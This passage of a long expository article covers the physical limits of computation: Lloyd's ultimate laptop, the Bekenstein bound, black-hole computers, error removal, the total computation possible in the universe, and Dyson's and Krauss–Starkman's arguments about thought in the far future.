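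Riedinger estimates that the limit would in principle still allow a quantum computer with a 6.5-kilowatt power supply to find a 128-bit key in under a nanosecond. His result doesn't conflict with Jordan's, because Jordan's packet has a low average energy but includes traces of much higher energy levels, which Riedinger's measure counts. So far the limit covers only search, though Riedinger expects that others can adapt it to different algorithms.

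### Energy as computational effort

Michael Frank went further than Lloyd by proposing that energy *is* the rate of computing. His *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* (2005) starts from the same turning clock hands as the proof of the Margolus–Levitin bound. It defines *computational effort* as the average angle the hands have turned through, weighted by the probability of each level. For a system with average energy E, the effort after a time t is Et/ħ, or E × t in joule-seconds, so energy is the effort per second. Reaching an orthogonal state takes an effort of at least h/4, and each step of a long sequence of distinct states takes at least h/2.

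Frank also defines the *difficulty* of an operation as the least effort with which any available set of interactions can perform it, where effort is measured for the input that takes the most. Flipping a qubit has a difficulty of h/2, twice the Margolus–Levitin minimum, because the input that takes the most effort is the upper energy level, which has twice the average energy of the state that flips. A gate that rotates a qubit half as far has half the difficulty.

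A system can accumulate effort, in Frank's sense, without computing anything. An atom in a single excited level accumulates it for as long as it stays there, although no measurement could detect a change. Frank chose the word "effort" partly because effort can be wasted. The amount also depends on where we set the zero of energy, which he usually puts at the ground state.

Frank defined effort so that energy equals effort per second, so Jordan's construction can't refute that claim. It does show that effort need not grow with the number of gates. In the worked example, the packet's total effort is about 11.5h for a program of any length, so the effort per gate approaches zero as the program grows. At h/4 per gate, a million gates would need an effort of 250,000h.

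Frank recognized that the answer depends on which interactions are available. If any interaction is allowed, a gate on many qubits is no more difficult than flipping one, but known ways of building it from small gates need more operations as the number of qubits grows. He thought realistic interactions, which act between neighbours, would probably make the effort grow too. Jordan's flat layout uses only such interactions, but the packet's effort stays constant. Frank's measure works better when applied to the worst possible starting state, such as a clock at a single reading, for which the effort grows as G², though an engineer who can prepare a wide packet has no reason to start the machine in that state.

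### Clocks and power

Even a machine that passes through orthogonal states needs something to time its gates. In *Quantum Frequential Computing*, Woods (2024) studies how the gate rate depends on power when the system that controls the gates is included. In most of his results, power means the machine's initial energy divided by its running time, whether or not any of that energy turns into heat.

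Woods's simplest model is a puck that slides without friction and triggers a gate each time it covers its own length. The puck's energy grows with the square of its speed, so for a fixed running time, four times the power only doubles the gate rate. He shows that the same square-root rule applies to any control system in a "classical" state, meaning one without squeezing. A *squeezed* state is more certain in one quantity, here the timing, and less certain in another. With squeezed control, the gate rate can grow in direct proportion to power.

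Woods calls a machine that beats the square-root rule a *quantum frequential computer*. He proves that some designs can run any program stored in memory and come as close as we like to proportional growth. The program can be an ordinary one, with bits that are definite 0s and 1s after every gate, because only the control system has to be quantum. The channel that loads new instructions can be classical. It has many lanes, and each lane needs to update its part of the memory only once per cycle, while the gates run far more often. In another version, the surroundings reset the control system after each cycle so that its errors don't build up. This machine can run indefinitely and produces heat in proportion to its power.

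These results describe how the rate grows at very high power, and Woods gives no figure for the power at which quantum control would begin to give an advantage. The advantage comes from putting more energy into each cycle, since shortening the cycles gives only the square-root growth. Woods suggests that improved lasers might supply the control but expects a useful machine to be hard to build.

Woods's upper limits assume that the memory reaches an orthogonal state at every gate, so they don't cover Jordan's machine. Lloyd's argument also leaves open whether a complete computer, with its clock and its program, can approach the speed limit for single state changes. Woods shows that the gate rate of such a computer can grow almost in proportion to its energy, but he doesn't show that it can reach 4E/h.

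### What Lloyd's figure still means

Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for one kilogram still applies to every conventional digital computer. The limit depends on how the machine runs rather than on the problem it solves, since Jordan's machine could also run an ordinary program if its gates were reversible.

The bound on single flips still holds. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) proposes using it to work out the least energy a quantum computer could be using from the speed of its fastest gate that takes some state to an orthogonal one.

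Jordan's result removes the proof that energy alone rules out a machine faster than Lloyd's, but it doesn't show that a kilogram of matter could exceed Lloyd's figure. Jordan counts energy from his machine's ground state, which leaves out the mass of the qubits and of whatever makes them interact, whereas Lloyd's mc² includes all of it. The speed limit for a computer of Jordan's kind would also depend on how closely its qubits can sit and how long signals take to pass between them.

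## Memory, signal delay and error removal in the ultimate laptop

The ultimate laptop's speed depends only on its energy, but its memory also depends on its size, because a kilogram's worth of energy can be arranged in more ways in a large box than in a small one. Counting the arrangements exactly would take a complete theory of particles and gravity, which nobody has, so Lloyd estimated the number with a method cosmologists use for the early universe, when hot radiation filled space.

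### A kilogram of radiation in a litre

To store as much as possible, a machine should spread its energy over as many particles as possible, because each one adds its own possible positions, directions and energies. Ordinary matter does this badly because a single proton at rest contains as much energy as about 7,000 of the photons in Lloyd's machine. Lloyd therefore assumed that the whole kilogram has turned into radiation, with no overall electric charge or rotation.

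Ordinary matter can't turn entirely into radiation by any process that physicists have observed, because all of those processes conserve the number of protons and neutrons minus the number of their antiparticles. Lloyd set this rule aside because a black hole that formed inside the machine and then evaporated would break it. A kilogram made half of matter and half of antimatter could turn into radiation without breaking the rule.

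Radiation at temperature T in a box of volume V has the energy

E = rπ²V(kT)⁴ / 30(ħc)³

where r counts the kinds of light particle in the box. Photons alone give r = 2, because light has two polarisations. If we put in 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules and a thousandth of a cubic metre, kT comes out at 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The temperature is then 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvin, about 40 times that of the Sun's centre.

The entropy of radiation is S = 4E/3T. This is a third more than E/T because the first joules go in while the box is still cool, and a joule adds more entropy at a low temperature than at a high one. For the laptop, the entropy is 2.04 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin. One bit is k ln 2, or 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, so the memory is 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. The box contains about 4 × 10³⁰ photons, so there are roughly five bits per photon.

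Lloyd fixed only the average energy in this calculation and let the energy spread vary. The total therefore applies to every way of dividing the energy among the gates, from a few fast ones to many slow ones.

The estimate leaves out every particle except the photon. Electrons and positrons are about 20 times too heavy to meet Lloyd's condition for counting a particle at this temperature. Neutrinos and gravitons (hypothetical particles of gravity) are light enough, and they would raise r from 2 to about 9. The memory would grow by just under half, because the two formulas combine to make it proportional to

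r^¼ × V^¼ × E^¾

If more kinds of particle share the same energy, the gas is cooler and has more entropy per joule. But the energy depends on the fourth power of the temperature, so even a large increase in the number of kinds cools the gas only slightly. Ten thousand times as many kinds of particle would give only ten times the memory. Lloyd could therefore estimate the memory without knowing which particles remain undiscovered.

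Volume has a weak effect on memory, so a box of 10,000 litres would store only ten times as much as one litre. Doubling the mass adds about 68 per cent to the memory but doubles the speed.

### Why temperature sets the speed of each bit

Dividing the laptop's 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second among its 2.1 × 10³¹ bits gives each bit 2.5 × 10¹⁹ flips per second. In terms of temperature, the rate is

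(3 ln 2 / 2π) × kT/ħ

or about a third of kT/ħ. A bit's speed depends on how much energy it has, and temperature measures energy per unit of entropy, which is energy per bit in different units. For radiation, the energy per bit is about half of kT. Other materials have slightly different constants, but the rate is always roughly kT/ħ when the machine uses all of its memory. A machine that used only a tenth of its memory could flip each of those bits ten times as fast.

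This rate is an upper limit. Photons hardly interact, so a box of them left to itself would process information far more slowly. To reach it, the operators would somehow have to make the photons interact 10¹⁹ times a second without disturbing anything else.

### Signal delay

Light takes 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds to cross the ten centimetres of the laptop. (A figure caption in the preprint of Lloyd's paper misprints this as 10⁹ seconds.) In that time, each bit can flip 8.5 billion times. Lloyd uses this ratio, the crossing time divided by the time a bit takes to flip, to measure how parallel a computer is. In a parallel machine, many parts work at the same time without waiting for one another, while a serial machine takes one step after another, and each step can use the result of the last.

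A signal takes about 10¹⁰ times as long to cross the ultimate laptop as a bit takes to flip, so the machine is extremely parallel. During one flip, light travels 12 picometres, about a tenth of the width of an atom. The bits are about 4 picometres apart, so each can exchange signals with only its nearest 150 or so neighbours before it flips again. In *Black Hole Computers*, Lloyd and Ng (2004) point out that no central clock could control the laptop. They compare it to a vast array of processors that work almost independently and share their results slowly.

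The laptop could therefore work on an enormous number of separate problems at once, but it could take only about three billion steps per second in a calculation where every step needs data from the far side of the box. That is roughly the clock speed of an ordinary processor.

### Compressing the machine

Signals cross a smaller machine faster. If we compress the kilogram without changing its energy, the total number of operations per second stays the same, but the radiation gets hotter and the memory shrinks. Each bit then has more energy and flips faster, which cancels most of the gain from the shorter distance. When the width falls by a factor of 10,000, the ratio of crossing time to flip time falls by only a factor of ten.

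The table shows what Lloyd's formulas give for photons alone. Including all the other known particles would increase the memory by less than a factor of three. The last row describes a black hole, for which different formulas apply.

| Width | Temperature (K) | Memory (bits) | Flips per bit per second | Crossing time ÷ flip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 5.9 × 10⁸ | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 8.5 × 10⁹ |
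| 1 mm | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 6.7 × 10²⁹ | 8.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁹ |
| 1 nanometre | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁻¹⁵ m (roughly a proton) | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 8.1 × 10²⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁶ |
| 3 × 10⁻²⁷ m (black hole) | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10³⁴ | 0.2 |

No known technology could come close to this compression. But a theorem about memory limits how parallel or serial a machine of any size can be.

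### The Bekenstein bound

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that an object of radius R and energy E can have an entropy of at most

S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc

He was trying to protect the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never decreases. If a box of hot gas falls into a black hole, the gas's entropy can no longer be observed from outside, so the law holds only if the hole's own entropy grows by at least as much. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, and the box increases that area by at least an amount proportional to the box's energy times its radius. The gravitational constant cancels out, so the bound also applies to objects whose gravity is negligible.

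The Bekenstein bound for the ultimate laptop is 1.3 × 10⁴² bits, about 60 billion times what the radiation can store. The bound matters more for signal delay than for memory, because it sets a minimum for RE/S. Lloyd's ratio of the time a signal takes to cross the computer to the time a bit takes to flip is proportional to RE/S, so it can't fall far below one. Only an object that stores as much as the bound allows, such as a black hole, can be fully serial.

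Physicists argued for decades about what the bound limits, because Bekenstein's terms were ambiguous. One objection was that the formula doesn't include r. More kinds of particle raise the entropy without adding energy, so with enough kinds the bound seemed to fail. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, recount how Horacio Casini settled on a version that could be proved. His version limits how well measurements inside a region can tell a state from empty space. To an observer confined to one region, even empty space looks noisy, and the noise contains every kind of particle. With many kinds, a single extra particle is hard to detect, so the additional states don't add usable memory.

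Hayden and Wang tested the bound on messages from a sender with access to all of space to an accelerating receiver who can see only part of it. The bound held for ordinary bits and qubits but failed for "zero-bits", a weaker resource useful for tasks such as checking whether a quantum state matches a given one. When they restricted the sender's space and energy as well, the bound held for zero-bits too. Anyone who writes and reads the laptop's memory from inside the litre is restricted in both ways, so the exception doesn't apply to them.

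### The black-hole limit

A one-kilogram object collapses into a black hole if it is compressed to a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. Lloyd could calculate the memory of a black hole more exactly than that of the litre of radiation, because black hole entropy has an established formula. It equals k times a quarter of the surface area, measured in units of the Planck length squared. The Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, is the scale at which gravity and quantum effects are equally important. The formula gives 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits for one kilogram, or nearly five petabytes.

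Radiation compressed to the size of the black hole, on the verge of collapse, would store only about 10¹² bits according to the photon formula, so forming the hole multiplies the memory by about 25,000. Ng (2008), in *Spacetime foam*, gives the general rule that the entropy of ordinary matter is at most about the ¾ power of its surface area in Planck units, whereas a black hole's entropy is proportional to the area itself. A theory of quantum gravity would have to explain where the additional states come from.

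The black hole still performs 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Each bit takes 7 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds to flip, as measured by a distant observer, while a signal needs only 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds to travel halfway around the surface. Every bit can therefore influence every other bit in the time one bit takes to flip, so the machine is serial.

Doubling a black hole's mass doubles its total speed and quadruples its memory, so each bit flips half as often. Lloyd and Ng present it as a general law that a black-hole computer's memory is proportional to the square of its total speed.

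Black holes also evaporate by emitting *Hawking radiation*, small ones quickly. Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram hole lasts about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, long enough for about 10³² operations on its 10¹⁶ bits. He assumed that it emits between ten and a hundred kinds of particle. At such a high temperature it probably emits more, which would shorten its life, so he called his estimate of the lifetime an upper bound. Lloyd and Ng give only 10⁻²¹ seconds, which would allow fewer than 10³⁰ operations. When it evaporates, the hole releases as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb.

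### Could a black hole compute?

Lloyd suggested that someone could program a black hole by encoding the input in the matter that forms it. The hole's internal physics would process the information, and the answer would emerge in subtle correlations among the particles of Hawking radiation. This would require making the hole, getting its interior to perform the intended calculation, and reading the result from the radiation. Nobody knew how to do any of these in 2000, and later work has made some of them look harder.

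Álvarez-Domínguez, Garay and colleagues (2024), in *No black holes from light*, calculated that focusing light cannot create black holes with radii between 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁸ metres, a range that includes the one-kilogram hole. A strong enough electric field produces pairs of electrons and positrons, which fly out at nearly the speed of light and carry energy away. The loss grows with the cube of the field strength, so the field levels off before the light is dense enough to collapse. By their formula, making a one-kilogram hole would take about 10⁵⁷ watts, compared with 10⁴¹ for the brightest quasars. Their approximations stop working at around 10⁵¹ watts, so the calculation rules out a gradual build-up of light but not every possible pulse.

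In *Light Black Holes from Light* (2025), the physicist Don Page describes how light could in principle form a black hole if two flat pulses with opposite polarisations collided head-on. Within each pulse, all the light travels in nearly the same direction, which prevents it from producing pairs. Where the pulses overlap, the magnetic field is stronger than the electric one, so few pairs form there either. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the pulses lose very little energy before a black hole swallows them. Page finds that such collisions could make black holes as light as about 10⁻⁸ kilograms, though he agrees that nobody is likely to do it. *Quantization of charged fields in the presence of intense electromagnetic fields* (2025), which repeats the 2024 calculation, describes the formation of black holes from light as "highly implausible" under present-day conditions rather than impossible.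 These arguments don't cover a black hole made by compressing matter.

Some theoretical work supports the idea that black holes run at Lloyd's speed limit. *Complexity Equals Action* (2015) proposes a way to calculate how fast a black hole's internal state grows in complexity, meaning the number of gates needed to produce it. If the proposal is right, electrically neutral black holes of every size reach the limit exactly, which would make them the fastest computers in nature. This result is for black holes in a theoretical kind of space whose boundary reflects radiation back. Cottrell and Montero note that the match depends on first fixing one adjustable constant, and that large black holes with nearly the maximum possible charge break the limit.

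Lloyd's figure for the black hole's lifetime is also disputed. Some theorists argue that the information stored in a hole makes it harder for the hole to decay, an effect they call *memory burden*. *Black Holes beyond General Relativity* (2026) summarises their argument that ordinary evaporation would stop no later than when the hole had lost half its mass, and that the hole would then either last for an extremely long time or decay in some new way. A one-kilogram hole is small enough for this to matter, so it could compute for far longer than 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Its answer would also take far longer to emerge, because it comes out in the radiation.

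In *The Forgetful Black Hole*, Ong (2026) argues that memory burden would require evaporation to write information into the hole, the hole to keep it, and the information to then affect how fast the hole evaporates. If each emitted particle leaves a tiny random trace, the traces mostly cancel. By Ong's formula, their total effect on a one-kilogram hole would be less than one part in 100 million. To slow evaporation noticeably, the traces would have to push in the same direction or be linked over a large share of the hole's life. Tom Banks has built a model in which a hole stores information for a long time but still evaporates normally. Ong's argument covers only information that builds up during evaporation, so it leaves open whether patterns from the hole's formation, where a programmer would put the input, could slow evaporation.

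Most physicists now think that the information does come out. Hayden and Preskill (2007), in *Black holes as mirrors*, worked out when, assuming that the hole scrambles information quickly and that someone can collect and control all of the radiation. Anything that goes in early stays hidden until the hole has radiated half of its entropy, and then it comes out quickly. For a hole with Lloyd's rate of evaporation, this happens about 65 per cent of the way through its life, and until then the radiation would reveal nothing about the input or the answer.

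Reading the radiation may be much harder than collecting it. In *Quantum Computation vs. Firewalls* (2013), Daniel Harlow and Patrick Hayden argued that the time needed to decode it grows exponentially with the entropy of the remaining hole. *The Firewall Paradox* (2014) compares this with the time a hole takes to evaporate. If M is the hole's mass in Planck masses (about 2 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms each), evaporation takes about M³ Planck times and decoding about e^(M²). For one kilogram, M³ is about 10²³, while e^(M²) is a number with almost 10¹⁵ digits. Their argument is a conjecture, and it does not apply once the hole has evaporated. At that point, however, the user would have to process roughly 10¹⁶ particles together in a quantum computer with about as much memory as the hole had, and with such a computer they would have little need of the hole.

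### Getting rid of errors

Lloyd's speed and memory figures assume that every operation succeeds. A computer can correct errors by storing data redundantly, but each correction leaves behind a record of the error. The machine must erase these records to make room for new ones, and erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which can escape only through the machine's surface.

Lloyd assumed that the heat from error removal leaves as thermal radiation at the temperature of the memory. At 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvin, every square metre of surface radiates 6.7 × 10²⁷ watts. A one-litre cube has a surface of 0.06 square metres, so it radiates 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun. (Lloyd gives the surface as 0.01 square metres, the area of one face, but his wattage is correct for all six.) If discarding a bit releases kT ln 2 of energy, the cube can remove 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second. It performs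 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations in that time, so it can remove every error only if at most about one operation in 10¹⁰ fails.

The tolerable error rate is close to the inverse of the parallelism ratio. Even if every bit in the machine streamed outwards at the speed of light, the surface could remove the contents of the memory only about once in the time light takes to cross the machine. Each bit flips around 10¹⁰ times in that period and can have at most about one error. A smaller machine can tolerate a higher error rate because its bits flip fewer times per crossing. By this reasoning, a kilogram compressed to a nanometre could tolerate about two errors in every 10⁸ operations.

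Even at an error rate of one in 10¹⁰, the laptop would radiate away all of its mass-energy in about a fifth of a nanosecond. Keeping it running would take about 4.5 billion kilograms of fuel per second, all of it converted into energy. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run below the speed limit. At a thousandth of the speed and the same temperature, it could tolerate a thousand times as many errors per operation.

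### A computer made of ordinary matter

Physicists already make matter much hotter than the ultimate laptop, but they don't control it well enough to compute with it. Lloyd's example is a collision between two atomic nuclei in the accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. He estimated that the fireball holds between 10⁴ and 10⁵ bits and lasts about 10⁻²⁵ seconds, long enough for roughly 10⁴ operations. Each bit would flip at most about once, and the experimenters could program the collision only by choosing the initial state of the nuclei.

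Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stays solid. It contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, so storing one bit on each would give 10²⁵ bits, about a millionth of the ultimate laptop's memory. Laboratories had already stored bits on individual nuclei and atoms by 2000. The electrical and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons allow about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, or about 10⁴⁰ operations per second in total.

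By the Margolus–Levitin bound, a bit needs only 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules to flip 10¹⁵ times a second. This is about one electronvolt, a typical energy for chemical bonds. All 10²⁵ bits together need about 1.7 million joules, less than half of what a kilogram of TNT releases. The rest of the kilogram's energy stays in its mass, as in any ordinary computer, so this computer is more than ten orders of magnitude slower than the ultimate laptop.

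Signal delays would matter less in this machine than in the laptop. When two electrons interact through their electric charge, the fastest gate takes about 215 times as long as light takes to travel between them, however far apart they are, so neighbouring bits have plenty of time to exchange signals. Crossing a ten-centimetre machine would still take a signal as long as about 300,000 flips, so this machine would also be highly parallel.

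Reading the memory would be a bottleneck. At 10¹² bits per second, a single channel would take thousands of years to read 10²³ bits, a hundredth of the total. Lloyd concluded that the machine would need many parallel channels.

Errors would be a bigger obstacle. At room temperature, a one-litre cube with no other cooling radiates about 28 watts, enough to remove 10²² bits per second. At 10⁴⁰ operations per second, no more than about one operation in 10¹⁸ could fail. Active cooling that removed a kilowatt would allow only about 36 times as many errors.

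## How much the whole universe can compute

The limits on a kilogram of matter apply to any amount of it, so Lloyd extended them to the whole universe in his 2002 paper. He defined the universe as the region within our *horizon*, the distance beyond which nothing has had time to affect us. He dropped factors such as 2π because he wanted only a rough power of ten.

### Operations since the big bang

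When the universe has age t, the region within the horizon has a volume of roughly c³t³. Lloyd took the average density of matter, ρ, to be about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre, or roughly one hydrogen atom in every two cubic metres. The energy of this matter is its density times the volume times c², or ρc⁵t³, which is about 2 × 10⁶⁸ joules at an age of 14 billion years.

By the Margolus–Levitin bound, this much energy allows roughly E/ħ operations per second, or 2 × 10¹⁰². The energy of a given amount of matter stays nearly constant as the universe expands, so Lloyd multiplied the rate by the age:

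operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰

The formula becomes simpler because the universe is close to its *critical density*, at which galaxies move apart just fast enough never to fall back together. Lloyd found this density by setting a galaxy's energy of motion equal to its gravitational energy. The result is about 1/Gt², where G is the gravitational constant, and so

operations ≈ t²c⁵/Għ = (t/t_P)²

Here t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the time light takes to cross one Planck length. The limit is therefore the square of the universe's age measured in Planck times. One factor of the age comes from how long the matter has had to compute, and the other from the growing amount of matter within the horizon.

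The two formulas agree only roughly. The universe is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ Planck times old, and the square of that is 7 × 10¹²¹, whereas the density formula gives 9 × 10¹¹⁹. Most of the gap comes from the factors Lloyd dropped. The exact critical density is about 12 per cent of 1/Gt², and matter supplies about 30 per cent of that density. The rest is *dark energy*, an energy of empty space that speeds up the universe's expansion. *A Heuristic Study of Temperature* (2025) gives a limit of about 1.3 × 10¹²² with dark energy included.

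Lloyd also estimated the contributions of gravity, radiation and inflation. The energy of gravity is negative and equal in size to the energy of matter, so counting it would only double the total. Radiation held most of the energy for roughly the first 50,000 years, and each photon had more energy then than it did later, after the expansion had stretched its wavelength. The possible rate of operations therefore grows without limit towards the big bang, but only as 1/√t, where t is the time since the big bang. The total is therefore finite, and at most twice what the same energy in the form of matter would have allowed. Many cosmologists think that a burst of extremely fast expansion, called inflation, came even earlier. Lloyd estimated that it contributed between 10⁸ and 10³² operations, a negligible share of the total.

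By Lloyd's generous estimate, all the computers in the world had performed about 2 × 10³¹ operations by 2002. The limit for the universe is almost 10⁸⁹ times as high. Both this limit and the figure for the ultimate laptop depend on the assumption that every operation takes its bits to an orthogonal state.

### How many bits the universe can hold

The universe could store the most information if all its matter turned into radiation, as in the ultimate laptop. Lloyd used the laptop's formulas to estimate this maximum as the number of operations to the power ¾, or about 10⁹⁰ bits. Each bit could then have flipped about 10³⁰ times since the big bang.

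The universe may hold many more bits if gravity can store information. Many physicists think that the surface area of any region limits the information in it, as with a black hole, a conjecture known as the *holographic principle*. The horizon has an area of about c²t². Dividing that by the square of the Planck length gives (t/t_P)² again, so the universe could hold about 10¹²⁰ bits, each of which could have flipped only about once. Lloyd warned that a reliable figure would need a full quantum theory of gravity.

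### Is the universe a computer?

Lloyd offered three ways to read his numbers and considered the first two uncontroversial. First, they are an upper bound on past computation, because a computer made from all the matter within the horizon could have done no more than this since the big bang. Second, they are the minimum number of bits and operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe in full detail, because it needs at least one bit for each bit it simulates and at least as many operations as the universe could have performed. This minimum doesn't apply to a simulation that leaves out detail.

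The disputed interpretation is that the universe is a computer that has actually performed about 10¹²⁰ operations. Few physicists would deny that particles register information, or that their interactions could carry out logic, but it is difficult to decide what counts as an operation. Lloyd counted one whenever an energy E was available for a time h/4E. That is reasonable for a quantum computer, whose builders arrange for a bit to flip in that time. But most of the known energy in the universe is the mass of protons and neutrons. By this count, a single proton in empty space performs about 9 × 10²³ operations per second, although it stays in its ground state and no measurement could detect a change. Michael Frank's measure of computational effort has the same problem with an atom that stays in one energy level. Lloyd left later work to settle whether his definition suits the universe as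 a whole.

Others have been less cautious. *Natural Intelligence* contains the flat statement "The universe computes." In *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, Beenakker (2007) proposed that the boundary between physics and metaphysics is the boundary between what can and can't be computed in the age of the universe.

In *Emergent Biological Principles and the Computational Properties of the Universe* (2004), the physicist Paul Davies started from Landauer's view that physical laws should not rely on calculations that nobody could carry out. He estimated that a protein made of a chain of n amino acids could take about 10²ⁿ different forms. Above 60 amino acids, this exceeds 10¹²⁰. He concluded that the laws governing atoms can't fully determine how larger proteins behave, which leaves room for new laws of biology. However, a good method for predicting a protein doesn't have to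 try every possible form, so the number of forms doesn't measure how much computation the prediction takes. Davies accepted that such shortcuts exist and raised his threshold to 92 amino acids to allow for some of them.

An experiment could test a different version of the idea, in which the universe runs on classical rules at the Planck scale. In *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation*, Katz and Kotler (2026) imagine space filled with computing elements one Planck length apart, each performing one operation per Planck time. The elements that could have affected us since the big bang would together have performed about 2⁸⁰⁶ operations, or 10²⁴³. This is far more than Lloyd's total because it counts classical operations and ignores his limit on energy.

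A classical computer is thought to need about 2ⁿ operations to imitate a quantum computer with n error-corrected qubits, so a quantum computer with a little over 800 could do more than this imagined universe. If each element could also use the results of every earlier event within its reach, the threshold would rise to 1,609 qubits. Companies plan to build machines with at least that many to break a widely used form of encryption, though experiments had reached only a few dozen by early 2026. The argument's weak point is that classical methods can break this encryption in far fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Katz and Kotler answer that a classical explanation would also have to reproduce every intermediate step of the quantum machine. A working machine would not be evidence against Lloyd's version, in which the universe is a quantum computer.

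### The limit on future computation

Even if the universe lasts forever, its accelerating expansion may limit how much it can compute. The expansion is accelerating apparently because the density of dark energy stays constant as space grows. If so, distant galaxies will eventually recede too fast for any signal to pass between them and us. The boundary of the region that can still affect us is an *event horizon*, and Davies calculated from its area that the universe will never hold more than about 10¹²² bits.

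In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated how much of the remaining energy one civilisation could collect. They imagined a shell of self-replicating machines that spreads out at almost the speed of light, turns matter into radiation and beams it home. Radiation from a machine that has gone more than halfway to the event horizon would never reach home, so only an eighth of the volume within the horizon is useful. The expansion also stretches the returning radiation, which leaves it with an eighth of its energy on average. The civilisation would receive about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

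The event horizon also sets a lowest temperature. It gives off faint radiation, much as a black hole does, at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and keeping a computer colder than that takes energy. Krauss and Starkman assumed that processing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, the Landauer limit. They divided the collected energy by this amount and got a maximum of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the whole future. If the machines instead stayed in place, computed with the matter they found, and sent home only the results, they would process about a sixth as many bits.

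This is close to Lloyd's figure for the past because both depend on the square of a time measured in Planck times. Lloyd used the age of the universe, and Krauss and Starkman used one divided by the rate of expansion, which is also about 14 billion years at present.

They also estimated that Moore's law, by which computing power doubles about every 18 months, can't last more than 600 years. That is 400 doublings, or a factor of about 10¹²⁰. The limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ applies to bits that each require kT ln 2 of energy, but a reversible computer could perform many operations for every bit it erased.

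### Dyson's scheme for endless thought

Before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, it seemed possible that thought could continue forever. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, asked whether living things could think infinitely many thoughts with finite energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on a living thing's structure, not on what it is made of. He also assumed that if a creature were copied with all its energies reduced by some factor, in surroundings colder by the same factor, the copy would have the same experiences more slowly. At half the temperature, each thought would take twice as long.

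Dyson measured a creature's complexity by Q, the entropy it produces per moment of consciousness, which he estimated at about 10²³ bits for a human. At temperature T, each moment uses about kQT of energy. The creature also thinks more slowly at lower temperatures, so the power it needs is proportional to T².

Slowing down isn't enough. A creature also has to radiate away its waste heat, and Dyson proved that the maximum rate at which its electrons can do this falls as T³. Below a certain temperature, it would produce heat faster than it could radiate it. His solution was for the creature to hibernate, stopping thought for long periods while its radiator keeps working.

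In Dyson's example, the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall as t⁻³ᐟ⁸. The rate of thinking is proportional to their product, t⁻³ᐟ⁴, so the total number of thoughts grows as t¹ᐟ⁴, slowly but without limit. Power is proportional to the rate of thinking times the temperature, so it falls as t⁻⁹ᐟ⁸, fast enough that the total energy used is finite. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

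The scheme fails in an accelerating universe because the temperature can't fall below that of the event horizon. According to *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, the creatures' temperature has to fall more slowly than that of their surroundings. That is possible if the expansion is slowing, when the background temperature falls as t⁻²ᐟ³, but not if the background temperature settles at a constant value. Each moment then requires some minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of moments. By Dyson's figures, all the energy that Krauss and Starkman's machines could collect would give a society as complex as humanity about 10⁸⁷ moments.

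Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999), argued that the scheme would fail even without acceleration. The alarm clock that ends each hibernation needs energy and would eventually break. Reversible computing could reduce the heat from thinking, but a being with finite memory must erase old memories to form new ones. A finite system also has gaps between its energy levels, and once the temperature is far below the smallest gap, it can no longer change.

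In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) accepted that the last objection was fatal to life that stores information in separate states, as a digital computer does. But he argued that a cloud of dust grains that expands as it cools would keep gaining possible states, so it could think for ever. This doesn't help in an accelerating universe, where the minimum temperature determines how much energy a thought uses, however many states the cloud has.

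### Waiting for a colder universe

The microwave radiation left over from the big bang is now at 2.7 kelvin. It will cool for about 1.4 trillion years, until the event horizon's own radiation takes over. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, concluded that a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should collect resources early and then wait for the universe to cool. They assumed it would use reversible computers but still have to erase bits to correct errors and create fresh memory. Each erasure would take about 10³⁰ times less energy in the far future. The mass-energy of the Earth alone could then power more erasures than that of the whole observable universe could today. They suggested that we see no aliens because alien civilisations are waiting.

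The full factor of 10³⁰ would be very hard to obtain. A computer heats itself as it runs, so it has to use energy slowly to stay cold. Near the lowest temperature, a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies could perform 10¹¹⁵ erasures, but it would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from each one. In what Sandberg and colleagues call a more realistic case, it runs at 10⁻⁸ kelvin on about as much power as a large power station produces, and performs 10⁹³ erasures in 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years. The gain over computing at today's temperature is then a factor of about 300 million.

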